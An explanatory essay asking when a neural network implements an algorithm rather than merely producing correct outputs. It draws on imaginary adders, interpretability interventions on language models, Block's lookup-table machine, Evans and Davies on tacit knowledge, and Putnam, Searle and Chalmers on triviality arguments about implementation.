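# When a neural network implements an algorithm and when it only produces the right outputs

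## Functions, algorithms and neural networks

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, receives the question "What is 23 + 34?" and outputs "57". The correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have worked through the digits as a schoolchild does, reproduced a total that occurred many times in its training text, or combined a rough estimate with a rule about last digits. Philosophers call the relation between a system and the algorithm it actually runs *implementation*, and what that relation consists of is an old problem about computers and brains. Neural networks have made it a practical problem too, because training, rather than a programmer, produces their procedures, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those procedures are.

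One correct answer does very little to show that the model added, since a device that prints "57" for every input would also be right whenever the sum is 57. A longer test rules that device out. If the model gave the correct total for every pair of numbers up to 99, it would be adding in the sense that its answers are the sums, but it might still not be adding in the sense a teacher has in mind, which requires reaching the answer by certain steps.

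### Function, algorithm and implementation

In modern mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs in which each input has exactly one output. Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed this definition in 1829, but until 1870 mathematicians thought it far too general to be useful. Two functions are equal if they have the same output for each input, which Paul Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, describes as keeping the graph and "forgetting the algorithm". Doubling a number and adding it to itself are therefore the same function. Likewise, the function a system computes is the pairing of its inputs with its outputs, whatever process produces those outputs. Given enough time, one could determine this function just by giving the system inputs and recording its outputs.

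An algorithm is a procedure that produces outputs from inputs through intermediate steps. The early examples came from arithmetic. In *The Art of Computer Programming*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth quotes a Leipzig dictionary of 1747 that explained the word by the four kinds of arithmetic calculation. The University of Washington's *Algorithm* lists Knuth's own requirements: an algorithm must finish after finitely many steps, define each step precisely, have an input and an output, and use only steps that whatever executes it can carry out.

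That leaves the notion of an algorithm imprecise, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, deliberately keep it that way. They require only that one can read an algorithm causally, as a set of variables that each get their value from certain others. We can then ask what the output would be if an intermediate value were different. We can't ask this about a bare pairing of inputs with outputs, because it has no intermediate values.

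Implementation is the relation between an abstract algorithm and a physical system, such as a neural network running on a chip, that really runs it. Most of the difficulty is in saying what really running an algorithm requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks how a concrete system can perform a computation when an abstract formalism defines what the computation is. A system does not seem to implement an algorithm just because the algorithm describes it accurately. Programs can simulate rivers and planetary systems, as the entry notes, but it does not follow that rivers compute. Formal definitions of implementation are attempts to say what else is required.

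In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a machine, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how the machine does this. It consists of a way of writing numbers and an algorithm that works on them, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of starting with the rightmost digits and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr observed that a child with a pencil and a cash register full of wires may be using the same algorithm, although they carry it out in physically different ways. He called the bottom level "hardware implementation", a narrower use of the word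 than the one above, where implementation links the bottom level to the middle one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to AI and places the study of artificial neurons and circuits at the bottom level. The claim that a network carries a digit is therefore a claim about the middle level based on evidence from the bottom level.

### What happens inside a network

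A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers, carried out by layers of simple units called *neurons*. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes each neuron as taking a weighted sum of the values that reach it, applying a fixed function to the total and passing the result to the next layer. The adjustable numbers are the multipliers in those sums, called *weights*, and the neurons' results are called *activations*. The activations depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one input to the next. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

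A language model takes text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write longer text, the system appends a likely token and runs the network again. A short sum may need only one run, called a forward pass. In Llama3-8B, one of four models studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so the model produces a total such as 57 in one forward pass. It writes no intermediate steps, so if it carries a digit, it does so in its activations.

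*Training* sets the weights. An optimization program compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, computes an error score and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the first and longest stage uses a huge body of text, and the desired output is the token that actually comes next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good replies. *Prompting*, the choice of what text to give the model, changes the input and therefore the activations, but not the weights.

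A score of this kind depends only on the network's outputs and doesn't constrain its intermediate activations. Any process that lowers the error is acceptable, so we cannot infer the *learned algorithm*, which is whatever procedure training has left in the weights, however untidy, from the training objective. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model can only predict tokens from the fact that its initial training rewarded token prediction. They call this inference the redescription fallacy.

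Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study neural networks can stop a network partway through a forward pass, set an internal state to any value they choose, and let the rest of the computation run. This is called an *intervention*. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

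Often the new value comes from running the same network on a different input. This is called an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its activations. They then ran it on "226 – 68 =", replaced one component's activation with the saved one, and measured how far the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. A large shift shows that the component matters for the answer, but not what it computes.

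### Three ways to add

Addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has few enough cases to list them all. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, counting 23 + 34 and 34 + 23 separately, and 199 possible sums, from 0 to 198. Three imaginary machines can compute this function without error.

The *stored-answer adder* holds a table with 10,000 entries. Given 23 and 34, it finds the entry for that pair and reads off 57.

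The *column adder* works from right to left. In each column it looks up the two digits and the incoming carry in a table, which gives a result digit and an outgoing carry for the next column. The table has 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and every column uses the same table. For 23 + 34 the machine looks up (3, 4, carry 0) and gets 7 with no carry, then (2, 3, carry 0) and gets 5. For 48 + 39 it looks up (8, 9, carry 0) and gets 7 with a carry of 1, then (4, 3, carry 1) and gets 8, so the total is 87. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tries to detect the incoming carry, outgoing carry and result digit in the activations of real models.

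The *estimating adder* combines two rules. The first estimates the sum by rounding each number to the nearest multiple of five and looking up the total of the rounded numbers. The second looks up the last digit of the sum from the last digits of the two numbers. The adder then outputs the number nearest the estimate that has the right last digit. For 23 + 34, the estimate is 25 + 35 = 60 and the last digit is 7, so the answer is 57. Either rule alone would usually fail to give the total, but the combination is always correct. This is because rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the true sum is within 4 of the estimate, while any other number with the same last digit is at least 6 away. There are 21 rounded values from 0 to 100, so the first rule needs a table of 441 entries. The second needs 100.

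These machines give the same answers on all 10,000 pairs, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. They differ a good deal internally and in how they scale to longer numbers. There are 10ⁿ numbers with at most n digits, so a machine that stores every answer needs 10²ⁿ entries, one for each ordered pair. The column adder needs more steps for longer numbers but no more entries.

| Digits in each number | Stored answers | Column table | Size and last-digit tables |
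|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 109 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 541 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 40,501 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 200 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |

For single digits, storing the answers takes the fewest resources of the three methods. For ten-digit numbers it is impractical, and the estimating adder is only slightly more practical if it has to store every estimate. A machine with tables only for two-digit numbers has no entry for 123 + 456, whereas the column adder can continue to a third column.

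Interventions also distinguish the machines. If we run the column adder on 23 + 34 but set the carry out of the right-hand column to 1, the value it has on 48 + 39, the output changes from 57 to 67. We can't do this to the stored-answer adder because it has no carry.

Damage has a similar effect. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. For example, a small fault in each adder can cause an error of ten, but on different sums. A column adder that loses its carries still gets 23 + 34 right but turns 48 + 39 into 77. An estimating adder that rounds to tens instead of fives gets 48 + 39 right but turns 23 + 34 into 47, because its estimate is now 50.

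### Looking up an answer is also an algorithm

The stored-answer adder literally implements an algorithm, just as the column adder does, rather than only producing the right outputs. Finding an entry in a table and reading it off is a definite, finite procedure with an input and an output, and a machine can carry it out, so it meets all of Knuth's requirements. The column adder itself only looks things up in each column. The estimating adder also implements an algorithm, since it follows its two rough rules as strictly as any textbook method.

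Much of the literature uses the word "algorithm" more narrowly. When Nikankin and colleagues conclude that their models add with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", they mean by an algorithm a robust, reusable procedure like the column method. They contrast it with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each respond to some pattern in the numbers. This is a real difference, but it is a difference between kinds of procedure. A network that "only produces the right outputs" still runs some procedure, just not the one somebody had in mind. It is therefore usually more useful to ask which algorithm the network runs and over what range of inputs it gives the right answers.

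That question has no single answer yet for trained networks, even when the task is addition. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit, much as the estimating adder does. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained on multiplication does build an explicit carry if the digits come in a suitable format. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) surveys such results and calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

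## The same answers from different processes

Someone who only needs correct totals has no reason to care which of the three adders is in the box. Philosophers have long argued over whether the process matters for minds, and whether one system could be intelligent and another not if both would respond identically to anything anyone could ask. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that this is possible. His example was a machine that works like an enormous version of the stored-answer adder, but stores conversations instead of sums.

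### Block's conversation machine

Block argued against a view that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test depends on the judge, who can make mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore restated the view without a judge, to make it harder to refute. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" rather than "disposition" so that a paralysed person, or a clever one feigning stupidity, still counts as intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than other people.

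His argument against the view has five steps.

1. English has finitely many words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. In some of these, everything one party contributes is sensible. A large team with a great deal of time could in principle list all of them and record them on tape.
3. A very simple machine could converse by searching the tape. If the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
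4. For an hour this machine would respond sensibly to anything, so it has the capacity that is supposed to make a system intelligent.
5. The machine is not intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

It follows that the capacity is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine Block called psychologism. This doctrine rules out one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. Block imagined Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as people do but have a different psychology, and he thought calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. Similarly, one can deny that reading from a full table is what a teacher means by adding without insisting on the column method.

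Most of the disagreement is about step 5. The philosopher Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that a robot that behaved like a speaker in the essential ways would deserve to be credited with knowledge of the language as much as a human would, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block had no proof to the contrary and relied on the judgement most people make once they learn how the machine works. He admitted that he could not say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires. That is reasonable when refuting a definition, since, as he pointed out, one can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one. But his approach gives little guidance on cases between the toaster and the Martian.

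Block also accepted that the machine can hold a conversation, but he argued that it isn't intelligent. His argument therefore doesn't show that a system with a stored table lacks the *ability* to do what the table lets it do, and anyone who claims this about a neural network needs a further argument.

### The builders and the size of the table

Block accepted that nobody could build the simplest version of the machine. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argued that the view he was attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, so a machine that is only logically possible can refute it. He also suggested ways to save tape, such as storing the conversations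 as a branching tree, so that shared openings appear only once, or restricting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English. He conceded that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

This seems right as a defence of the conceptual point, but it means the example is no guide to how real systems work. If a real system converses well, the size of the table it would need is an excellent reason to think it isn't using one.

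Another objection is that the machine only passes on its programmers' intelligence, since one of them thought of any clever pun it makes. Block partly agreed, and compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he thought that if designers equip a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then displays is its own. He attributed the original machine's lack of intelligence mainly to its elementary processing, not its borrowed answers. In a footnote, he judged that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Programmers don't think up a neural network's replies, but if Block is right, a network that acquired a table of answers in training is no more intelligent than a machine whose table somebody typed in.

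Another reply accepts that processing matters and tries to identify what is wrong with the machine's processing. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to add this to the definition of intelligence, so that sensible responses would count only if the system produced them without such an explosion. Block answered that this concedes psychologism, since it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was ambiguous, because it could require a system either to postpone the explosion for long enough, which a trimmed version of his machine may do, or to avoid it altogether, which human beings may fail to do.

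*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), makes the point in terms of how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size. Growth is polynomial if the requirement rises like n² or n³ for a task of length n, and exponential if it rises like 2ⁿ or 10ⁿ. Aaronson uses the conversation table to argue that anyone who thinks no computer could pass the Turing test must show that passing it would take impossible amounts of time or memory. He assumes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such exchanges would not fit in the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle use it to reproduce either side.

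Aaronson also reported a bolder response from other critics to John Searle's argument that a program could pass the Turing test and understand nothing. These critics agreed that a giant table would not understand its replies. But they thought a compact, efficient program with the same replies would be different, because to explain how so small a program does so much, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson found this response extremely interesting because it would make the gap between polynomial and exponential growth significant for the nature of minds, but he was reluctant to take a position on it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) argues that the table itself shows only that enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum.

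For addition, the argument from size can be made with numbers. Llama3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which at 16 bits each hold at most 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. A full table of six-digit sums has 10¹² entries of 21 bits, or about 2 × 10¹³ bits, which is over a hundred times too many. If such a network got every six-digit sum right, we would know without looking inside that it had not stored them one by one. A full table of three-digit sums has only a million entries of 11 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of what the weights can hold, so the network's size would not rule out a stored table. Millière and Buckner give similar reasons for thinking that language models are not literally Block's machine: they produce text that is absent from their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

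Ruling out the table still leaves more than one possible procedure, because the column adder and the estimating adder are both compact but work differently.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that *fits* a rule from behaviour that a rule *guides*. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, as the law of falling bodies describes a falling stone. A rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, so the law does not guide the stone. The distinction applies to compact procedures as much as to tables.

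Quine was concerned with grammar, where linguists can write two different sets of rules that allow exactly the same English sentences. What English speakers say fits both sets equally well, and ordinary speakers can't state either one, so on Quine's definition neither guides them. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers nevertheless have a particular grammar in their heads and use it unconsciously. Quine did not dismiss this idea, but he wanted to know what evidence could favour one set of rules over another that allows the same sentences.

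*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the same problem for a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules because they classify it differently. The three adders give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so no such test case exists for them.

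Chomsky replied that the problem Quine raised is not specific to language. In every science, the evidence fits more than one theory, yet astronomers still draw conclusions about the inside of the sun from the light that leaves its surface. Linguists also have evidence beyond the list of permitted sentences. They can ask which grammar a child could learn from the speech children hear, and which fits what is known about other languages. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from identical behaviour that there is nothing more to find out, but it doesn't specify which further evidence bears on which procedure.

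Two systems are usually called weakly equivalent if they compute the same function. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called them *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same algorithm, step for step, where the steps are basic operations that the system's fixed architecture provides. Suppose two systems add numbers column by column, but one looks up 7 + 4 in a table while the other starts at 7 and counts up four times. They follow the same procedure if adding a column counts as one step, but not if the steps are the basic operations used to add it. We therefore have to settle what counts as a single step before we can settle whether two systems run the same algorithm.

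Pylyshyn's main evidence was timing. Strongly equivalent systems should slow down on the same inputs. The counting adder should take longer over 7 + 9 than over 7 + 2, while the adder with the table need not. Psychologists can time people this way, but timing helps little with a language model that adds in a single forward pass, because every sum goes through the same layers.

### A language of a hundred sentences

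In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a different kind of evidence, using an imaginary language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) sets out two theories of what the sentences mean. One has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. The other has 21: ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates are true of, and one is the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the thing named. Both theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so a speaker's understanding of them fits both.

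Evans thought that one of the two descriptions could still be the right one for a particular speaker. A speaker whom the list describes has 100 separate internal states, one behind each sentence. A speaker who knows the parts has 20, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the response to any one sentence, and each state helps cause the responses to ten sentences. Evans expected neurophysiology to settle the question eventually, but patterns of learning and loss would already be strong evidence. A speaker who has met *Fb* and *Ga* and then understands *Fa* on first hearing probably knows the parts. A speaker who loses all ten sentences containing *a* at once after an injury probably knows them too.

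Evans called such states *tacit knowledge*, although he did not think they were beliefs. If a man believes that a substance is poisonous, he may avoid it, keep it from his family, or give it to an enemy, depending on what he wants. A rat that has been sick from the substance only avoids it. The state behind a word is like the rat's aversion because it does only one thing, which is to help the speaker understand sentences. The idea therefore applies easily to machines, even if they have no beliefs.

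Wright noticed that Evans's theory has 21 axioms, but Evans described only 20 states of knowledge to match them. Evans defined knowledge of a name as a disposition to understand sentences that combine it with familiar predicates, and defined knowledge of a predicate in the corresponding way. A speaker with all 20 dispositions therefore understands every sentence, so knowing the remaining axiom, the rule for combining names with predicates, would add nothing.

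The philosopher Martin Davies refined Evans's proposal so that the extra axiom corresponds to something in the speaker. His mirror constraint requires the causal structure inside the speaker to match the structure of derivations in the theory. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker should have one state that helps to explain the response to each of them. A 20-axiom alternative to the 21-axiom theory builds the rule of combination into each predicate, so that the axiom for *F* says that *F* followed by any name is true if the thing named is bald. Learning and losing words would look the same on both theories. Davies found further evidence in how speakers would adapt to a change in usage. For example, the community might start using *F* with a name to say that the thing named *used to be* bald, and change every other predicate in the same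 way. A speaker with a single state for combination could pick this up from a few sentences and reinterpret all 100. A speaker with the rule built into each predicate would have to revise ten states. Davies discussed the comparison in a 1987 paper whose subtitle asks whether a five per cent difference can matter.

Wright also objected that Evans's definitions are circular, because they define knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. He granted that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has this feature, but he wanted each disposition to be specified independently of the others. The circularity is less of a worry for a machine whose parts we can locate and examine one at a time.

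His more serious objection was that the evidence from learning and loss supports only the claim that some single state is involved in every sentence containing *a*, which is less than Evans wanted. Adding that claim to the plain list of 100 meanings would explain the same data without saying that the state has to do with what *a* *refers to*. Wright preferred to work out first what program could produce the ability, as an engineer might for a homing pigeon, and then ask how the creature embodies it. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, replied that this alternative presupposes the mirror constraint instead of replacing it. That seems plausible, since "embodying" a program has to mean more than producing its outputs. But Wright's objection about what the shared state does still needs an answer, and the adders make it easier to see what one would look like.

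### Damaging the adders

The stored-answer adder corresponds to the speaker with 100 separate meanings, and the column adder to the speaker who knows the parts. If we damage one entry in the full table, say the one for 27 + 34, the machine gets that sum wrong but still gets the other 9,999 right.

Suppose one entry in the column adder's shared table is damaged. The entry for 7 + 4 with no incoming carry should give the digit 1 and a carry of 1, but it now gives something else. The machine uses this entry in two situations.

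- **In the ones column**, it uses the entry whenever the first number ends in 7 and the second in 4, as in 27 + 34. The tens digits can be anything, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 such sums.
- **In the tens column**, it uses the entry whenever the tens digits are 7 and 4 and no carry arrives from the ones, as in 71 + 43. The ones digits must then total 9 or less. If the first is 0, the second can be any of ten digits; if the first is 1, any of nine; and so on down to one digit if the first is 9. That makes 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 sums.

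No sum uses the damaged entry in both columns. The only candidate is 77 + 44, but its ones column produces a carry, so its tens column should use a different entry. The damage therefore makes 100 + 55 = 155 sums wrong. The total depends on which entry is damaged. For 2 + 3 with no incoming carry it is 154, because 22 + 33 uses the entry twice. For 7 + 4 with an incoming carry it is 45, because only the tens column can receive a carry.

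The estimating adder fails in other patterns. Damage to its last-digit entry for 7 and 4 makes the 100 sums with those endings wrong but doesn't affect 71 + 43. It uses its estimate for 25 + 35 to add any number from 23 to 27 to any number from 33 to 37, so an error of ten or more in that estimate makes those 25 neighboring sums wrong.

| Damaged entry | Sums spoiled | Example spoiled | Example unharmed |
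|---|---|---|---|
| Full table, 27 + 34 | 1 | 27 + 34 | 37 + 34 |
| Column table, 7 + 4, no carry in | 155 | 71 + 43 | 75 + 48 |
| Last-digit table, 7 and 4 | 100 | 37 + 34 | 71 + 43 |
| Estimate table, 25 + 35 | 25 | 23 + 36 | 37 + 34 |

The two adders also learn differently. A column adder taught from worked sums with the carries shown needs 100 sums with a carry out of the ones column to fill in the 100 entries that have an incoming carry. Those same sums can cover the 45 carry-free entries whose digits total 10 or more. Another 28 sums, each using two entries, cover the remaining 55. After these 128 well-chosen examples, the column adder can do the other 9,872 sums correctly. A stored-answer adder taught the same 128 sums could answer only those, like the imaginary student in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) who has memorised the answers to a tutor's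 reused questions. Correcting the damaged column entry during practice on 27 + 34 also repairs the other 154 sums that use it.

Wright's objection applies here too. Someone could build a table of all 10,000 answers and put a single fuse on the 155 that the damaged column adder gets wrong. When the fuse blows, the machine fails on those 155 sums, although it has no columns and never carries. So a pattern of failures can show that certain answers have a common cause without showing that the cause involves addition.

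We can tell the two machines apart by changing the shared part instead of breaking it. If we change the column entry for 7 + 4 to give the digit 2 instead of 1, but keep the carry of 1, then 27 + 34 becomes 62 instead of 61, and 71 + 43 becomes 124 instead of 114. The error is 1 when 7 + 4 is in the ones column and 10 when it is in the tens column, as the column method predicts. No setting of the fuse would produce these errors. This partly answers Wright, because it gives a reason to describe the shared part by its role in the arithmetic, not just as something many answers depend on.

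Some evidence of this kind comes from language models. Budding describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's internal association so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to Berlin instead of Paris. The model's answers to related prompts also changed. For instance, it answered that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This resembles Davies's test of revision, since one change inside the model altered many outputs to fit the new content. Budding takes the result as convincing but preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

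Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. In many networks, each piece of information is spread over a large number of weights, and each weight contributes to many pieces of information, so there may be no single state that underlies all the answers of a given kind. Critics have objected that his criterion then puts such a network in the same class as a lookup table, which is odd if the network can handle inputs that weren't in its training data. Whether the criterion has this consequence depends on what counts as a single state. An entry in the column table is easy to identify. A pattern across thousands of activations might also qualify, but if any pattern can qualify, it becomes too easy to find one that matches the algorithm we hoped to find.

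## Matching physical states to computational steps

The danger of finding a match too easily also arises for physical systems other than neural networks. Around 1990, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a rock or a wall matches nearly any program if we can choose the match freely. They were attacking the *computational theory of mind*, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. But if they were right, saying that a network carries digits would also tell us nothing about it, since a rock would do so too.

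### The simple mapping account

Their target was a natural definition of implementation, the *simple mapping account*. We can describe a computation as a set of states with rules for which state follows which. On this account, a physical system implements the computation if there is a map *f* from its physical states to the computational states such that whenever the system goes from physical state *p* to physical state *q*, the rules take *f(p)* to *f(q)*. An electronic column adder meets this definition if we map a high voltage on a certain wire to "carry 1", a low voltage to "carry 0", and so on for the digits. A machine made of gears meets it under a different map.

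In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) finds the account attractive because it adds nothing to the mathematics of computation. But the account does not restrict which physical states can be matched to which computational steps.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam helped found the computational theory of mind in the 1960s. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences can affect. A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam began with automata that receive no inputs, so each state has exactly one successor.

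In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) quotes and analyses the proof. In his presentation, we take any object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps changing it.
2. Let s₁ be the set of exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
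3. Define *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *abababa* while the automaton goes through ABABABA, so the transitions agree.

The same seven sets will serve for any other automaton without inputs, such as one that counts down from 3 and stays at 0.

| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Alternating automaton | Countdown |
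|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | 3 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | 2 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | 1 |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | 0 |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | 0 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | 0 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | 0 |

Many people first object that *a* and *b* are heaps of unrelated states rather than proper states. Chalmers didn't rely on this objection, because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He also rejected the objection that the states change their meaning over time. The clock only specifies which exact states belong to which group.

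Searle made a similar claim in 1990 with much less argument. He said that the molecules in the wall behind him could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) gives Searle's general thesis that, for any program and any sufficiently complex object, there is some description of the object under which it implements the program. Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and isn't part of the physics. Schweizer credits the philosopher Jack Copeland with the proof that Searle left out.

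Both arguments threaten the computational theory of mind only when combined with the premise that anything that implements the right computation has a mind, which Chalmers calls *computational sufficiency*. If rocks implement every computation, they would then have minds. Some critics still argue this way about machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, treats the rock's supposed experiences as a reason to reject the premise. Most defenders of the theory have instead looked for a stricter definition of implementation.

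### Causes and what would have happened

One stricter definition requires each physical state to cause the next. This excludes a film of an adding machine, since no frame causes the one after it. Putnam thought his rock met the condition, because the rock's state at a given time, together with the outside influences on it, determines how it changes. Chalmers replied that Putnam's argument also relies on knowing the influences during the following minute. If a knock at 12:01 could have sent the rock into a different state, then being in *a* didn't reliably lead to *b*.

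A causal condition alone excludes accidental matches, but many systems still satisfy it because it doesn't distinguish computing from other lawful processes. A planet's position and velocity, for example, cause its later position as reliably as one state of an adder causes the next.

Chalmers also required the match to cover transitions that never take place. Suppose an automaton's rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method assigns no physical states to them. The rock matches only one *trace*, the sequence of states from a single run. Chalmers argued that to implement the automaton, the rock would also need states for C and D, and it would have to go into a D state if it were ever in a C state. This last requirement is *counterfactual*, meaning that it concerns what would happen in circumstances that may not arise.

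Putnam complained that counterfactuals depend on vague judgements about which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one. Chalmers's condition avoids this difficulty because it requires the transition to occur in all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in the relevant state, as a law of nature would.

The condition creates a problem for theories of consciousness. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined blocking a part of a machine that is idle during a particular run. The run itself is unchanged, but some counterfactuals about the machine become false, and it is hard to believe that this could remove an experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, has a similar purpose but uses a weaker version of Putnam's result, claiming only that every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program over a limited time.

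These objections have less force when the question is which algorithm a system runs. We ask whether an adder carries because we want to predict what it will do with other sums, and we can't predict that from a trace of 23 + 34. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes the related point that computers are useful tools only because their counterfactual behaviour is reliable. It also notes the main rejoinder, that someone free to define physical states in any way can match the full counterfactual structure as well. Chalmers himself had shown how to do this.

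### A clock, a dial and a memory

Chalmers found that a system needs only two simple parts to meet the causal and counterfactual conditions for implementing every automaton without inputs. One is a *clock*, which goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. The other is a *dial*, which could even be marks on a rock, as long as it has as many settings as we like and stays where someone sets it.

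We write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at position i and the dial is at setting j. To implement the four-state automaton above, we assign its states as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 | Clock at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

If the dial is at 1, the system alternates between A and B. If it were at 2, the system would go from C to D and then to A. All the automaton's rules hold, including those for C and D, and they hold reliably because nothing disturbs the clock. For an automaton with more unvisited states, we use more dial settings. The clock's last position has no successor, so Chalmers assumed a clock that never runs out of new states.

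He blamed this on the choice of automaton. Without inputs, an automaton can only go through a fixed sequence of states until it repeats itself, whereas a person would have acted differently in different circumstances. A better description of a mind or an adder has to include inputs.

Putnam accepted that automata with inputs and outputs are harder to match, because a rock, for example, doesn't produce the required outputs. But he claimed that any system that gives the right output for each input implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Two machines that compute the same function would then implement the same automata, so there would be no computational difference between their processes. Putnam concluded that if having a mind consists in having a certain computational organisation, then it consists in having certain dispositions to behave.

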